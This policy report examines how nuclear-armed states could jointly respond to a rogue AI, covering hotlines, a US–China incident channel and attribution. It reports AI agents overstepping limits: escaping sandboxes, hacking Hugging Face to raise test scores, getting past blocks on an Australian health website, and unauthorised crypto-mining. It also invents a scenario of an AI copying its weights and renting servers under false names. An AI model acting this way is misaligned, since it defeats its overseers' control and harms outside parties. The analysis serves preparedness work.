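# Coordinating nuclear-armed states against a rogue AI: what a joint emergency response would require and what stands in the way

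## What a rogue AI emergency is, and why nuclear-armed states would have to coordinate

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control, in ways its developers and users did not intend, and causes or threatens serious harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most such events would be a matter for the company that built the system, and perhaps for its government. A few could spread across many countries at once, including some that aim nuclear weapons at each other. Their governments would have to shut the system down on their own territory at roughly the same time, without mistaking one another's countermeasures for the start of a war.

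These definitions stay close to the ones in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more narrowly, as only those cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in Gruetzemacher, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*). AI companies lost control of their systems several times in 2026 under the wider definition, but no company has yet disclosed a case that meets the narrower one.

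### When an incident outgrows one company or one country

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, bases a taxonomy on the narrower definition. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan helps, and only work done beforehand is useful. If regaining control is possible but very costly, the right response depends on the kind of failure.

Loss of control can be adversarial, where the AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it, or accidental, where nothing resists them. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock market flash crash. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic cut-offs, set up in advance, that separate the systems and reset quickly, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. An adversary would adapt to circuit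 breakers, so Gruetzemacher instead proposes a series of deliberate steps for adversarial cases, each authorised at a higher level than the last and held in place until someone has confirmed that the threat is gone.

Three classes of severity then set how much infrastructure a government should be ready to switch off.

| Class | What the harm justifies | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
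| 0 | Measures inside a single data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed test environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Real restrictions on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying compute, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on compute |
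| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production, at catastrophic cost | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

(Compute here means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run advanced AI.)

International action begins at Class 1 for an adversary and at Class 2 for an accident. This difference makes sense because an accident tends to stop once somebody breaks the links that feed it. A country can therefore often protect itself from an accident by disconnecting its own systems, whereas an adversary that loses its servers in one country can keep operating from another.

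The taxonomy is a first attempt, and Gruetzemacher is open about its gaps. The boundaries between the classes are unclear, and the paper does not explain how officials would tell an adversary from an accident during an incident. Gruetzemacher also leaves geopolitics aside, except to concede that no single nation could manage a major, widely spread incident without either cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. The paper's rule of thumb is to use a class of containment once the harm from the incident is about as large as the harm the containment would do. This is difficult to coordinate because governments would compare those harms separately, and a state whose power grid is down will reach a different answer from one whose grid still works.

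### How seriously to take it in late 2026

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how models built by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. They were in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and could reach only an internal service for downloading approved software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to get into other OpenAI systems, and from there reached the open internet. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of material related to the test, broke in, and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI identified the agents as its own models five days after Hugging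 Face announced the attack.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced tighter controls on 18 August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that another of the company's agents got out on 20 September by sending queries to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses, and that the company stopped training again. Other companies and countries face the problem too. ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that developers affiliated with China's Alibaba found in March that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and was then trying to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

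One of these incidents crossed a border. In June an OpenAI agent looking up health statistics ran into blocks on an Australian government website, found a way round them, reached non-public files and wrote its own files to the server. OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australia on 10 September, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long". Nobody has reported that copies of the model were running in Australia, and OpenAI needed no foreign government's help to stop its own agents. An emergency would require states to act together if working copies of an AI system were on machines in several countries and no single company or government could switch them all off.

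*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop.

The question has also reached the UN Security Council, which heard from Bengio and three AI company heads on 23 September. Bengio told members they faced a threat "none can contain alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were right to warn. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz,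 *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia's delegate agreed that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to set its own controls (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026, for China's state news agency).

Many informed people think a true rogue AI emergency is still remote, and they have good arguments. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's headlines into four events. In three of them the weak point was ordinary infrastructure, and the fourth was a controlled study. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once audited systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed, since the models could connect to a download service. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that people chose the July models' goal, tools and permissions. It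 interprets the episode as cheating on a test and finds no proof of a general hostile goal.

An AI that cheats on a test is also far from one that threatens a country. Vermeer supposes that an AI system dangerous enough to justify extreme measures might need extensive control over key systems, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and goals that lead it to endanger people on a large scale. Nothing any company disclosed in 2026 comes close to meeting all three conditions.

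The sceptics seem right about motive, and that better engineering would have prevented much of what happened. But a response plan does not depend much on motive. The July agents broke into Hugging Face without any hostile motive towards it, and OpenAI's improved defences lasted about a month. The extreme scenario is unproven, and the case for preparing rests mainly on how badly an improvised response could go among the particular states involved.

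### Why the nuclear-armed states matter

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. The first five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5), and each can veto its decisions.

Two of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States and China, hold most of the compute behind the most capable AI. Reuters calls them the two dominant players in the field. An AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity wherever it runs, and only the government of the country where these are located can lawfully order them shut down. If a system had spread to both countries and only one ordered a shutdown, the system would still have ample infrastructure to run on in the other.

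A government that could not get cooperation might be tempted to act alone, and many of its options would look like an attack. Suppose the United States could not reach anyone in Beijing and sent hackers to delete copies of the AI on Chinese servers. Chinese network defenders would see an American intrusion into their data centres in the middle of an unexplained crisis. They could not quickly confirm that its purpose was benign, and they would have some reason to doubt it even if Washington told them.

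The danger is greatest where it touches nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders, or withholds, the use of nuclear weapons. In the largest arsenals it works roughly as follows. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars then track the missile. Officers at a command centre judge whether the tracks are real and alert the country's leader. If the leader gives an order, it travels to missile crews, submarines and bombers over protected links, with codes that prove it is genuine. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so the leader may have only minutes to decide.

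A rogue AI could disrupt these systems without breaking into them. Warning sites and communications links need power and working networks. Armed forces keep backups for both, but a long blackout, or a countermeasure that cut the wrong network, could still leave a warning centre with missing or garbled data. Missing data is itself alarming, because a state planning a nuclear strike would have reason to blind its enemy first.

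One countermeasure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Vermeer considers it as a last resort for destroying the hardware a rogue AI depends on, and warns that without prior communication between governments it would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike.

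### An invented emergency

In a hypothetical case, a US company is testing a new AI system built for long software projects. During the test, the system copies its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, to machines outside the company. It rents more servers under false names. By the time engineers notice, copies are running in commercial data centres in the United States, China and India. The company can stop the copies on its own machines but not the others.

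Over the next day, power grids fail in several countries. Some of the failures look like sabotage, and others might be ordinary breakdowns made worse by operators rushing to disconnect. Then the missile-warning network of one nuclear-armed state stops receiving part of its data. Technicians cannot tell whether the blackouts, the AI system or a foreign military is the cause.

Which countries officials suspect will depend on whose network the AI is running on. If the network is American, officials in Washington will suspect China and Russia. If it is Chinese, officials in Beijing will note that an American company built the system now running on Chinese servers.

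On Gruetzemacher's scale, this is an adversarial case of at least Class 1 if the copies are resisting control, and it may be heading for Class 2. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar RAND exercise, in which players acted as senior US officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran the exercise four times, each time with only one government represented, while the invented case needs at least three.

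### The steps of a joint response

Gruetzemacher sets out the usual order for handling an incident: detect it, verify it, contain it, remove the threat and recover. This order is close to standard practice in computer security and suits a single organisation or government. When several governments respond together, each must also persuade the others of what it knows and what it has done. At the Security Council, Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for secure channels between governments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

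In the invented case, a joint response would have to go through these steps:

1. **Warn the other governments.** Washington hears from the company that copies are loose and has to tell Beijing and Delhi before they find the copies themselves. For this it needs an incident channel, a standing line for reporting serious AI incidents, which the United States and China took up in 2026.
2. **Establish the cause.** Investigators have to work out whether the AI system, a rival state or plain bad luck brought down the grids and disturbed the warning network. Security specialists call this attribution.
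3. **Choose the countermeasures.** The options run from switching off the rented servers to cutting networks and power. The governments need to pick ones that work together, since copies that survive in one country can spread again once the others reconnect.
4. **Agree how to check.** Each government will want evidence that the others have really shut down their copies. Between states this is the meaning of verification: checking by inspection, sensors or records that a state has done what it promised. (Gruetzemacher uses the word for confirming that an incident is real.) The checks have to come before the orders, because few leaders would black out their own data centres on trust.
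5. **Give the orders.** In each country, somebody with legal authority over private data centres, networks and power companies has to issue the instructions, and at the agreed time.
6. **Prevent escalation.** The armed forces of all nine nuclear-armed states need to know what is about to go dark and why. This work starts with the first warning and lasts until the networks are back, and it is hardest while the fault in the missile-warning network has no explanation.

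## Warning other governments of an AI emergency

In the hypothetical emergency, officials in Washington have to warn Beijing and Delhi about the copies of the AI on their servers. To do that well, they must be able to reach someone with the authority to act at any hour and prove that the message comes from the US government. They also have to separate what they know from what they are guessing, and say what they want the other government to do, even if that is only to wait a day before blaming anyone.

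In its message to Beijing, the United States might say that an AI system from a named company copied itself off the company's machines about twenty hours ago, and that copies are running in at least two Chinese data centres, whose addresses it would give. It would say that American investigators do not know whether the system caused the power cuts. It would list the American data centres it will disconnect, give the time, and state that its armed forces are not preparing any operation. It would ask China to isolate the machines, keep their records, and report at once if its missile-warning network loses data.

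Sending these addresses would reveal something about how closely American agencies watch Chinese networks. It would also let Beijing find a working copy of one of the best American models, which a Chinese laboratory might prefer to study rather than delete. Officials could reasonably spend hours deciding whether to send them. With a standing channel, they can have that debate before the emergency.

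### Hotlines and notification treaties

Governments began building systems for urgent warnings after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war and found ordinary diplomatic messages too slow. The Soviet embassy in Washington handed its telegrams to a runner from the telegraph company, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his staff "could only pray" the runner would hurry. Lawfare, a national security publication, retells this story in arguing for an AI hotline. Most proposals for AI emergency warnings borrow from four Cold War systems.

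| System | What triggers a message | What goes in it | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Nothing fixed: leaders use it when they think an emergency calls for it | Free text, each side writing in its own language | Operators and translators at all hours; the American end is in the Pentagon |
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | A possible accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation, unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if any of these could lead to nuclear war | Immediate notice, with no set form | No staff of its own; urgent messages go over the hotline |
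| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Events listed in arms-control agreements, plus voluntary notices | Short standard forms | Duty officers around the clock, in the US State Department and the Russian defence ministry |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, likely course and measurements | National contact points and a centre at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on call at all times |

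The hotline's first real crisis came in June 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had not known that the line ended at the Pentagon, and staff had to connect it to the White House. On the fourth day of the war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and US aircraft took off towards it from a carrier. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going only to investigate. A government about to black out part of its own network would similarly need to explain an alarming move before the other side drew its own conclusions.

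The 1971 agreement comes closest to covering the invented emergency, because interference with missile-warning systems is one of its triggers. If the faulty warning network were Russian or American, its owner might already have to notify the other side. But when a training scenario got into the live American warning computers in November 1979 and produced what looked like a full Soviet attack, Washington appears to have sent Moscow no notice. The story reached the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter. In 1983 a Soviet system wrongly indicated an American strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, as *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) recounts. The Soviet authorities kept the incident quiet, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. The trigger is weak because the side with the fault also decides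 how dangerous the fault is, and in both cases officials could have argued that they caught the mistake before any risk of war arose.

The risk reduction centres were more bureaucratic and are probably a better model for a duty desk. They use short standard forms, and Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, sees a side benefit in drawing one up for AI, because it would force governments to start thinking about technical and procedural questions. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. The warning arrived, but it is hard to show that it changed Russia's behaviour.

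Since then the centres have had fewer messages to carry. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notices required by New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, part of what Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes as a general weakening of the arrangements for managing nuclear risk.

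A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced it only two days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a power station in Sweden. States responded by adopting the nuclear accident convention that September, but it has not stopped governments from keeping silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident there, and no government has ever sent a notice. Governments that do give notice can also make mistakes. When Slovenian regulators told neighbouring countries about a coolant leak at a reactor in 2008, they used a form marked as an exercise.

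Two aspects of nuclear accident reporting matter for AI. The convention covers accidents at private companies within a state's jurisdiction as well as at government sites, which works because national regulators already require reactor operators to report. Radiation also drifts across borders, where neighbours can measure it. An AI system that copies itself to rented servers may leave evidence only in the records of the companies involved, so a government that said nothing would be less likely to be caught.

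### The US–China incident channel

The US and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said during the visit that the two governments were negotiating protocols to prevent the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Both governments worried about non-governmental groups obtaining advanced models, according to the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026). At that stage, the talks focused on people misusing AI, with little sign of a plan for AI that nobody controls.

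On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Three days earlier, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) had reported related proposals from a group of American and Chinese experts. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty, and the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. Those controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the proposal. Their account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the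 exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

They accepted within a week. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own version of the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
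| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a channel for "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence" (SI). The Chinese text does not use it. This difference may not mean much, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and the texts otherwise match closely. But the scope of the agreement depends on what the term means. If SI means all AI, a coding agent that breaks into a server could be an SI incident, but if it means only some future, more powerful kind, the agent is outside the agreement. Someone will have to settle the definition before a duty officer can fill in an incident report.

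In its separate account of the leaders' meeting, China went a little further than either text, saying that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control". It also spoke warmly of the new forum, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. A working group of officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to the Chinese defence ministry's statement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). An AI emergency that touched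 missile warning would need both the AI safety channel and the military one, and no public source explains how they would connect.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the channel on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. Bessent also cautioned that the two countries' interests would not always align. China's public summary did not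 list these areas of work, although Chinese ministries had cited the risk of AI escaping control when they proposed new export controls on the technology.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies were due to meet in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, the obvious occasion for the promised exchange. Neither government appears to have published an account of an exchange by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. The two countries have agreed to have a channel, but they have not publicly settled its thresholds, staffing or duties.

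*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes that the same forum develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The choice of staff could matter as much as the procedures. When the Biden administration held AI talks with China, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. So far a finance minister and a vice-premier have done much of the negotiating on this channel. They can get an agreement signed, but the channel will also need staff who can understand a technical alert at any hour and know whom to contact.

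### Testing the channel on the Medicare incident

A real test case is the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, in June 2026. The site publishes figures from the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the agent got in during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and reported no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records.

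Australia is not a party to the US–China channel, so strictly speaking there would have been nothing to report on it. But suppose the server had belonged to the Chinese health ministry.

Under Bessent's September wording, the incident would have had to count as a national security event to be reported. American officials would probably have decided that it did not, because an agent looking for health statistics had found some it was not supposed to see. Chinese officials who discovered that an American AI had written files to a government server might have considered it more serious. The November wording, a "serious incident", leaves room for the same disagreement. As with the 1971 agreement, the government that has to report the event also has the most reason to play it down.

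*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that no working criteria exist for when an AI incident should go beyond national handling, and proposes a common framework. A summary by Gomez and Machado, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describes thresholds for identifying incidents where countries must coordinate to contain the harm or respond together. The Medicare incident would fall below these thresholds on its own, since OpenAI could stop its agent without help. But Gomez and Machado also want definitions to cover patterns of incidents, and the Medicare incident might qualify as part of one, given that OpenAI's models broke out of test environments in July and again in September.

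That threshold suits the containment of harm, but a channel between nuclear-armed rivals must also prevent misreadings. A lower threshold seems better for that purpose, one that covers any known intrusion by one country's AI into the other government's systems, whatever the damage. A short notice that the intruder was a runaway test agent would take little effort and could keep the other government from guessing wrong about what it was. However, such intrusions may become common, and each notice would be an admission that the other side could use in court or in the press. Companies would lobby against the lower threshold. One answer is to keep routine notices apart from urgent alerts, so that duty officers do not learn to ignore the line after many reports of small incidents.

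No threshold would have produced an earlier warning, because nobody could have warned anyone until OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August, and for some weeks after that only people at a private company could have done so. Al-Sayed treats this as the main limit of the Cold War model. The risk reduction centres carried news of what governments had done with their own weapons, whereas private companies do the leading AI research, and US regulation of it has been light. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. That seems too strong, since a company in trouble may well call its government unprompted, as in the invented emergency. But a delay of weeks would be several times longer than that entire emergency.

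### Whether a channel helps without agreed rules

The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and accidental escalation less likely. She thinks critics should not judge it by the standards of arms control. It restrains neither country's AI, does not change the balance of power between them, and has no enforcement or verification. Washington and Beijing compete fiercely over AI, but both worry about its part in nuclear decisions, and in 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both can accept the channel because it takes nothing away from either side.

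Lonergan also points out that Chinese officials see the risks of AI as a matter of regime and party security as well as international security. Beijing might therefore want "incident" to cover an American model that spreads political material in China, but no US administration is likely to agree to report that.

Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is more worried about the missing definitions. According to EconoTimes' summary of his argument, the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one. A technical failure could then look like an attack even with a communication line in place.

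The 1963 hotline had no criteria and worked well enough in 1967, and Washington and Moscow did not agree on specific triggers until eight years after they built it. It may therefore be reasonable to open a line for AI emergencies first and define its triggers later. However, the hotline connected leaders, who could decide what was worth a message. An AI alert would start with a company engineer and pass through a duty officer, who needs to know which events to send on and has no authority to improvise. If Washington warned Beijing in the hypothetical emergency and Beijing had no agreed next step, Chinese officials might spend the first hours working out what the warning obliged them to do. LaRoche seems right that a fast-moving emergency needs criteria, and Lonergan seems right that a channel without them is better than none. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested starting with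 small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could hinder even those.

All this assumes that the other government answers the call. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States and that Washington said was spying. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister the same day. Beijing refused, and later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a call. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, a White House adviser on Asia, had complained that the few times Washington had used its hotline to Beijing, it had "rung in an empty room".

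Sceptics see the balloon incident as evidence that China treats crisis lines as a favour to grant or withhold. *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the same incident as a reason for the two countries to start developing confidence-building measures for military AI.

China's refusal to take Austin's call about the balloon is also an imperfect guide to how it would treat an AI warning. A call between ministers is a diplomatic act, so refusing it is a form of protest, whereas a written notice reaches a duty desk even if officials there don't want to talk. Beijing also had little to gain from the call, because the United States had already shot down the balloon, but it would gain a great deal from learning that a foreign AI was running in its own data centres. Regular use of the line would also reveal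 any failure to staff it before a crisis. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, calls for regular non-emergency exchanges for this reason, and would keep the channel narrow and voluntary so that neither side gains an advantage from it.

These replies address how to deliver a warning better than the politics around it. China cancelled several military exchanges in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If an AI emergency began during a similar dispute, the channel might already be closed just when each side was most likely to suspect the other.

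### Proving that a warning is genuine

An AI that can spread across borders can presumably also write a convincing diplomatic note or imitate a president's voice. A writer for China-US Focus warns that floods of AI-made audio, video and news could disrupt a rival's decisions and further strain strategic stability. A government might cut off its own networks because of a forged alert, or leave copies of the AI running because of a forged reassurance. The easiest tactic would be to send so many fakes that officials stopped trusting genuine messages.

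The designers of the 1963 hotline were mainly worried about eavesdroppers, but their system also guarded well against forgery. It carried text by teleprinter, with no voice link. Operators scrambled each message with a paper tape of random characters that they used only once. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages, and its embassy delivered the matching copies by hand to the other capital. A message that unscrambled into sensible text had almost certainly come from someone with the right tape.

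A digital signature does the same job today. Before any crisis, American diplomats would give their Chinese counterparts a long number, called a public key, in person. The matching private key would stay inside a sealed device in Washington. When an officer sends an alert, the device uses the private key to compute a signature from the full text. Software in Beijing checks the signature against the text and the public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Each alert includes a date and serial number so that an attacker can't pass off an old alert as new. For more assurance, Beijing can send a fresh random number over a separate circuit and ask Washington to sign that too. As long as the officers on both ends ignore any warning without a valid signature, a forger can't raise a false alarm even with a perfect imitation of the president's voice.

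The signature shows only that somebody with access to the device sent the message. If the rogue AI had broken into the American terminal, it could send false messages with valid signatures. The device should therefore have no connection to any other network, and two officers should have to approve each message. A call from the embassy could confirm the most drastic requests. Each check takes minutes, which a government can spare if the message is about rented servers, but perhaps not if its missile-warning screens are going blank.

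The line also has to keep working during the emergency. The hotline's first cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. An AI channel that depended on the public internet and the local power grid could fail in the first hours of the invented case.

Cryptography can verify which government sent a warning, but not whether that government is telling the truth. China could receive an authentic American message blaming a runaway AI for an intrusion and still wonder whether American hackers had done it on purpose.

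### Governments with no line to call

Of the 36 pairs among the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States and China seem to have agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Some other pairs have lines for different purposes. Britain and France have each had links with Moscow since the 1960s. India and Pakistan agreed in 2007 to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, and their senior officers have a telephone line between headquarters. The officers used that line to arrange the ceasefire that ended several days of fighting in May 2025.

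In the hypothetical emergency, India has copies of the AI system on its servers but no incident channel with either of the other two countries. Washington would have to reach Delhi through an embassy or contacts between computer security agencies. Pakistan may have no copies, but its officers would see Indian networks go offline without explanation, a year and a half after the two countries fought a war. India could use the military line to explain why, but whoever answered would be expecting news about the border and would have to pass a strange report about an American AI up the chain of command.

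The quickest improvement is probably an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines, which Lawfare mentions as an alternative to a new hotline. It would mostly require some training and a shared form, with little new equipment. A more ambitious plan would copy the IAEA, whose emergency centre receives one notice and passes it on to every member. No international body does this for AI. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues for starting with two countries, because a small group is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing political agendas. That is sensible advice for getting a channel built, but if an emergency had already reached India, governments would still have to make most of the calls separately.

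Some governments would be hard to warn by any route. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it would be awkward to discuss a fault in the systems that control them. North Korea stopped answering routine calls from South Korea in April 2023. A warning from Washington would reach it, if at all, through a telephone at the Korean border or through its diplomats at the United Nations in New York.

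## Telling a rogue AI from an attack by a rival state

A valid signature would show Beijing that the warning came from Washington, but not that it was true. Washington would probably send much the same message whether the AI had escaped or American hackers had planted it on Chinese servers.

Choosing between these accounts is a problem of attribution, which in computer security has usually meant identifying the people behind an attack. Investigators could nearly always assume that people were behind it.

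### How investigators attribute a cyberattack

Investigators start with the victim's machines. They copy the disks and memory, list the programs that ran and the accounts that ran them, and note which outside addresses the machines contacted. Those addresses usually belong to servers that the attackers rented or hijacked, often in several countries, and investigators must get records from each owner before they can trace the attack further. They also compare the code and servers with those from earlier attacks. US prosecutors did this with NotPetya, a program that spread by itself in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Their charges against six Russian military intelligence officers drew on disk-wiping code and servers that linked NotPetya to the same unit's earlier operations (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

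Attackers can plant traces that point to someone else. *The Sony hacking scandal and the blame game* (The Japan Times, 2015) gives two examples, a human language in the code and working hours that match a particular time zone. The Russian officers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea imitated North Korean code. Governments therefore also look for secret evidence, such as an intercepted conversation or data from inside the attackers' network. They consider motive too, but it is weak evidence by itself because several rivals usually gain from the same damage.

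Rid and Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is "what states make of it", not, as is commonly thought, a technical puzzle that investigators either can or cannot solve. A government has to decide how sure it needs to be before it acts and how much of its evidence to reveal.

Governments have usually taken weeks or months to publicly blame another state for a cyberattack. The US government blamed North Korea less than four weeks after hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures in November 2014, and outside experts doubted the finding until the FBI released more evidence. In February 2022 an attack disabled a satellite internet service that Ukraine's army used, and the US government blamed Russia on 10 May, according to ORF America (2023), a Washington think tank. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) dates the WannaCry ransomware outbreak to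 May 2017 and the public accusation against North Korea to December. Charges over NotPetya, another cyberattack, came more than three years after the attack.

Governments often know who carried out an attack some time before they announce it, so these delays overstate how long identification takes. But even after Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI took five days to recognise that its own agents were responsible, and in the hypothetical emergency power grids start failing within a day.

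### Which system acted, who ran it, and whether anyone ordered it

The Hoover Institution's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Malik and colleagues divide attribution similarly for autonomous weapons and stress that an answer at one level does not settle the others. If a rogue AI is suspected, investigators need to find out which system acted, who built or ran it, and whether anyone ordered it to act.

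The first of these may be the easiest. In the invented case, Chinese technicians can seize a rented server, find the model on it and compare it with a fingerprint from the American company. A match also identifies the builder. It is harder to find out who is running the copies, because somebody or something rented the servers under false names. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how the owner of a system attacked by an AI agent has a record of the agent's requests but cannot see who is behind them. An escaped AI that nobody is running looks much the same as one run by a careful operator who left no trace.

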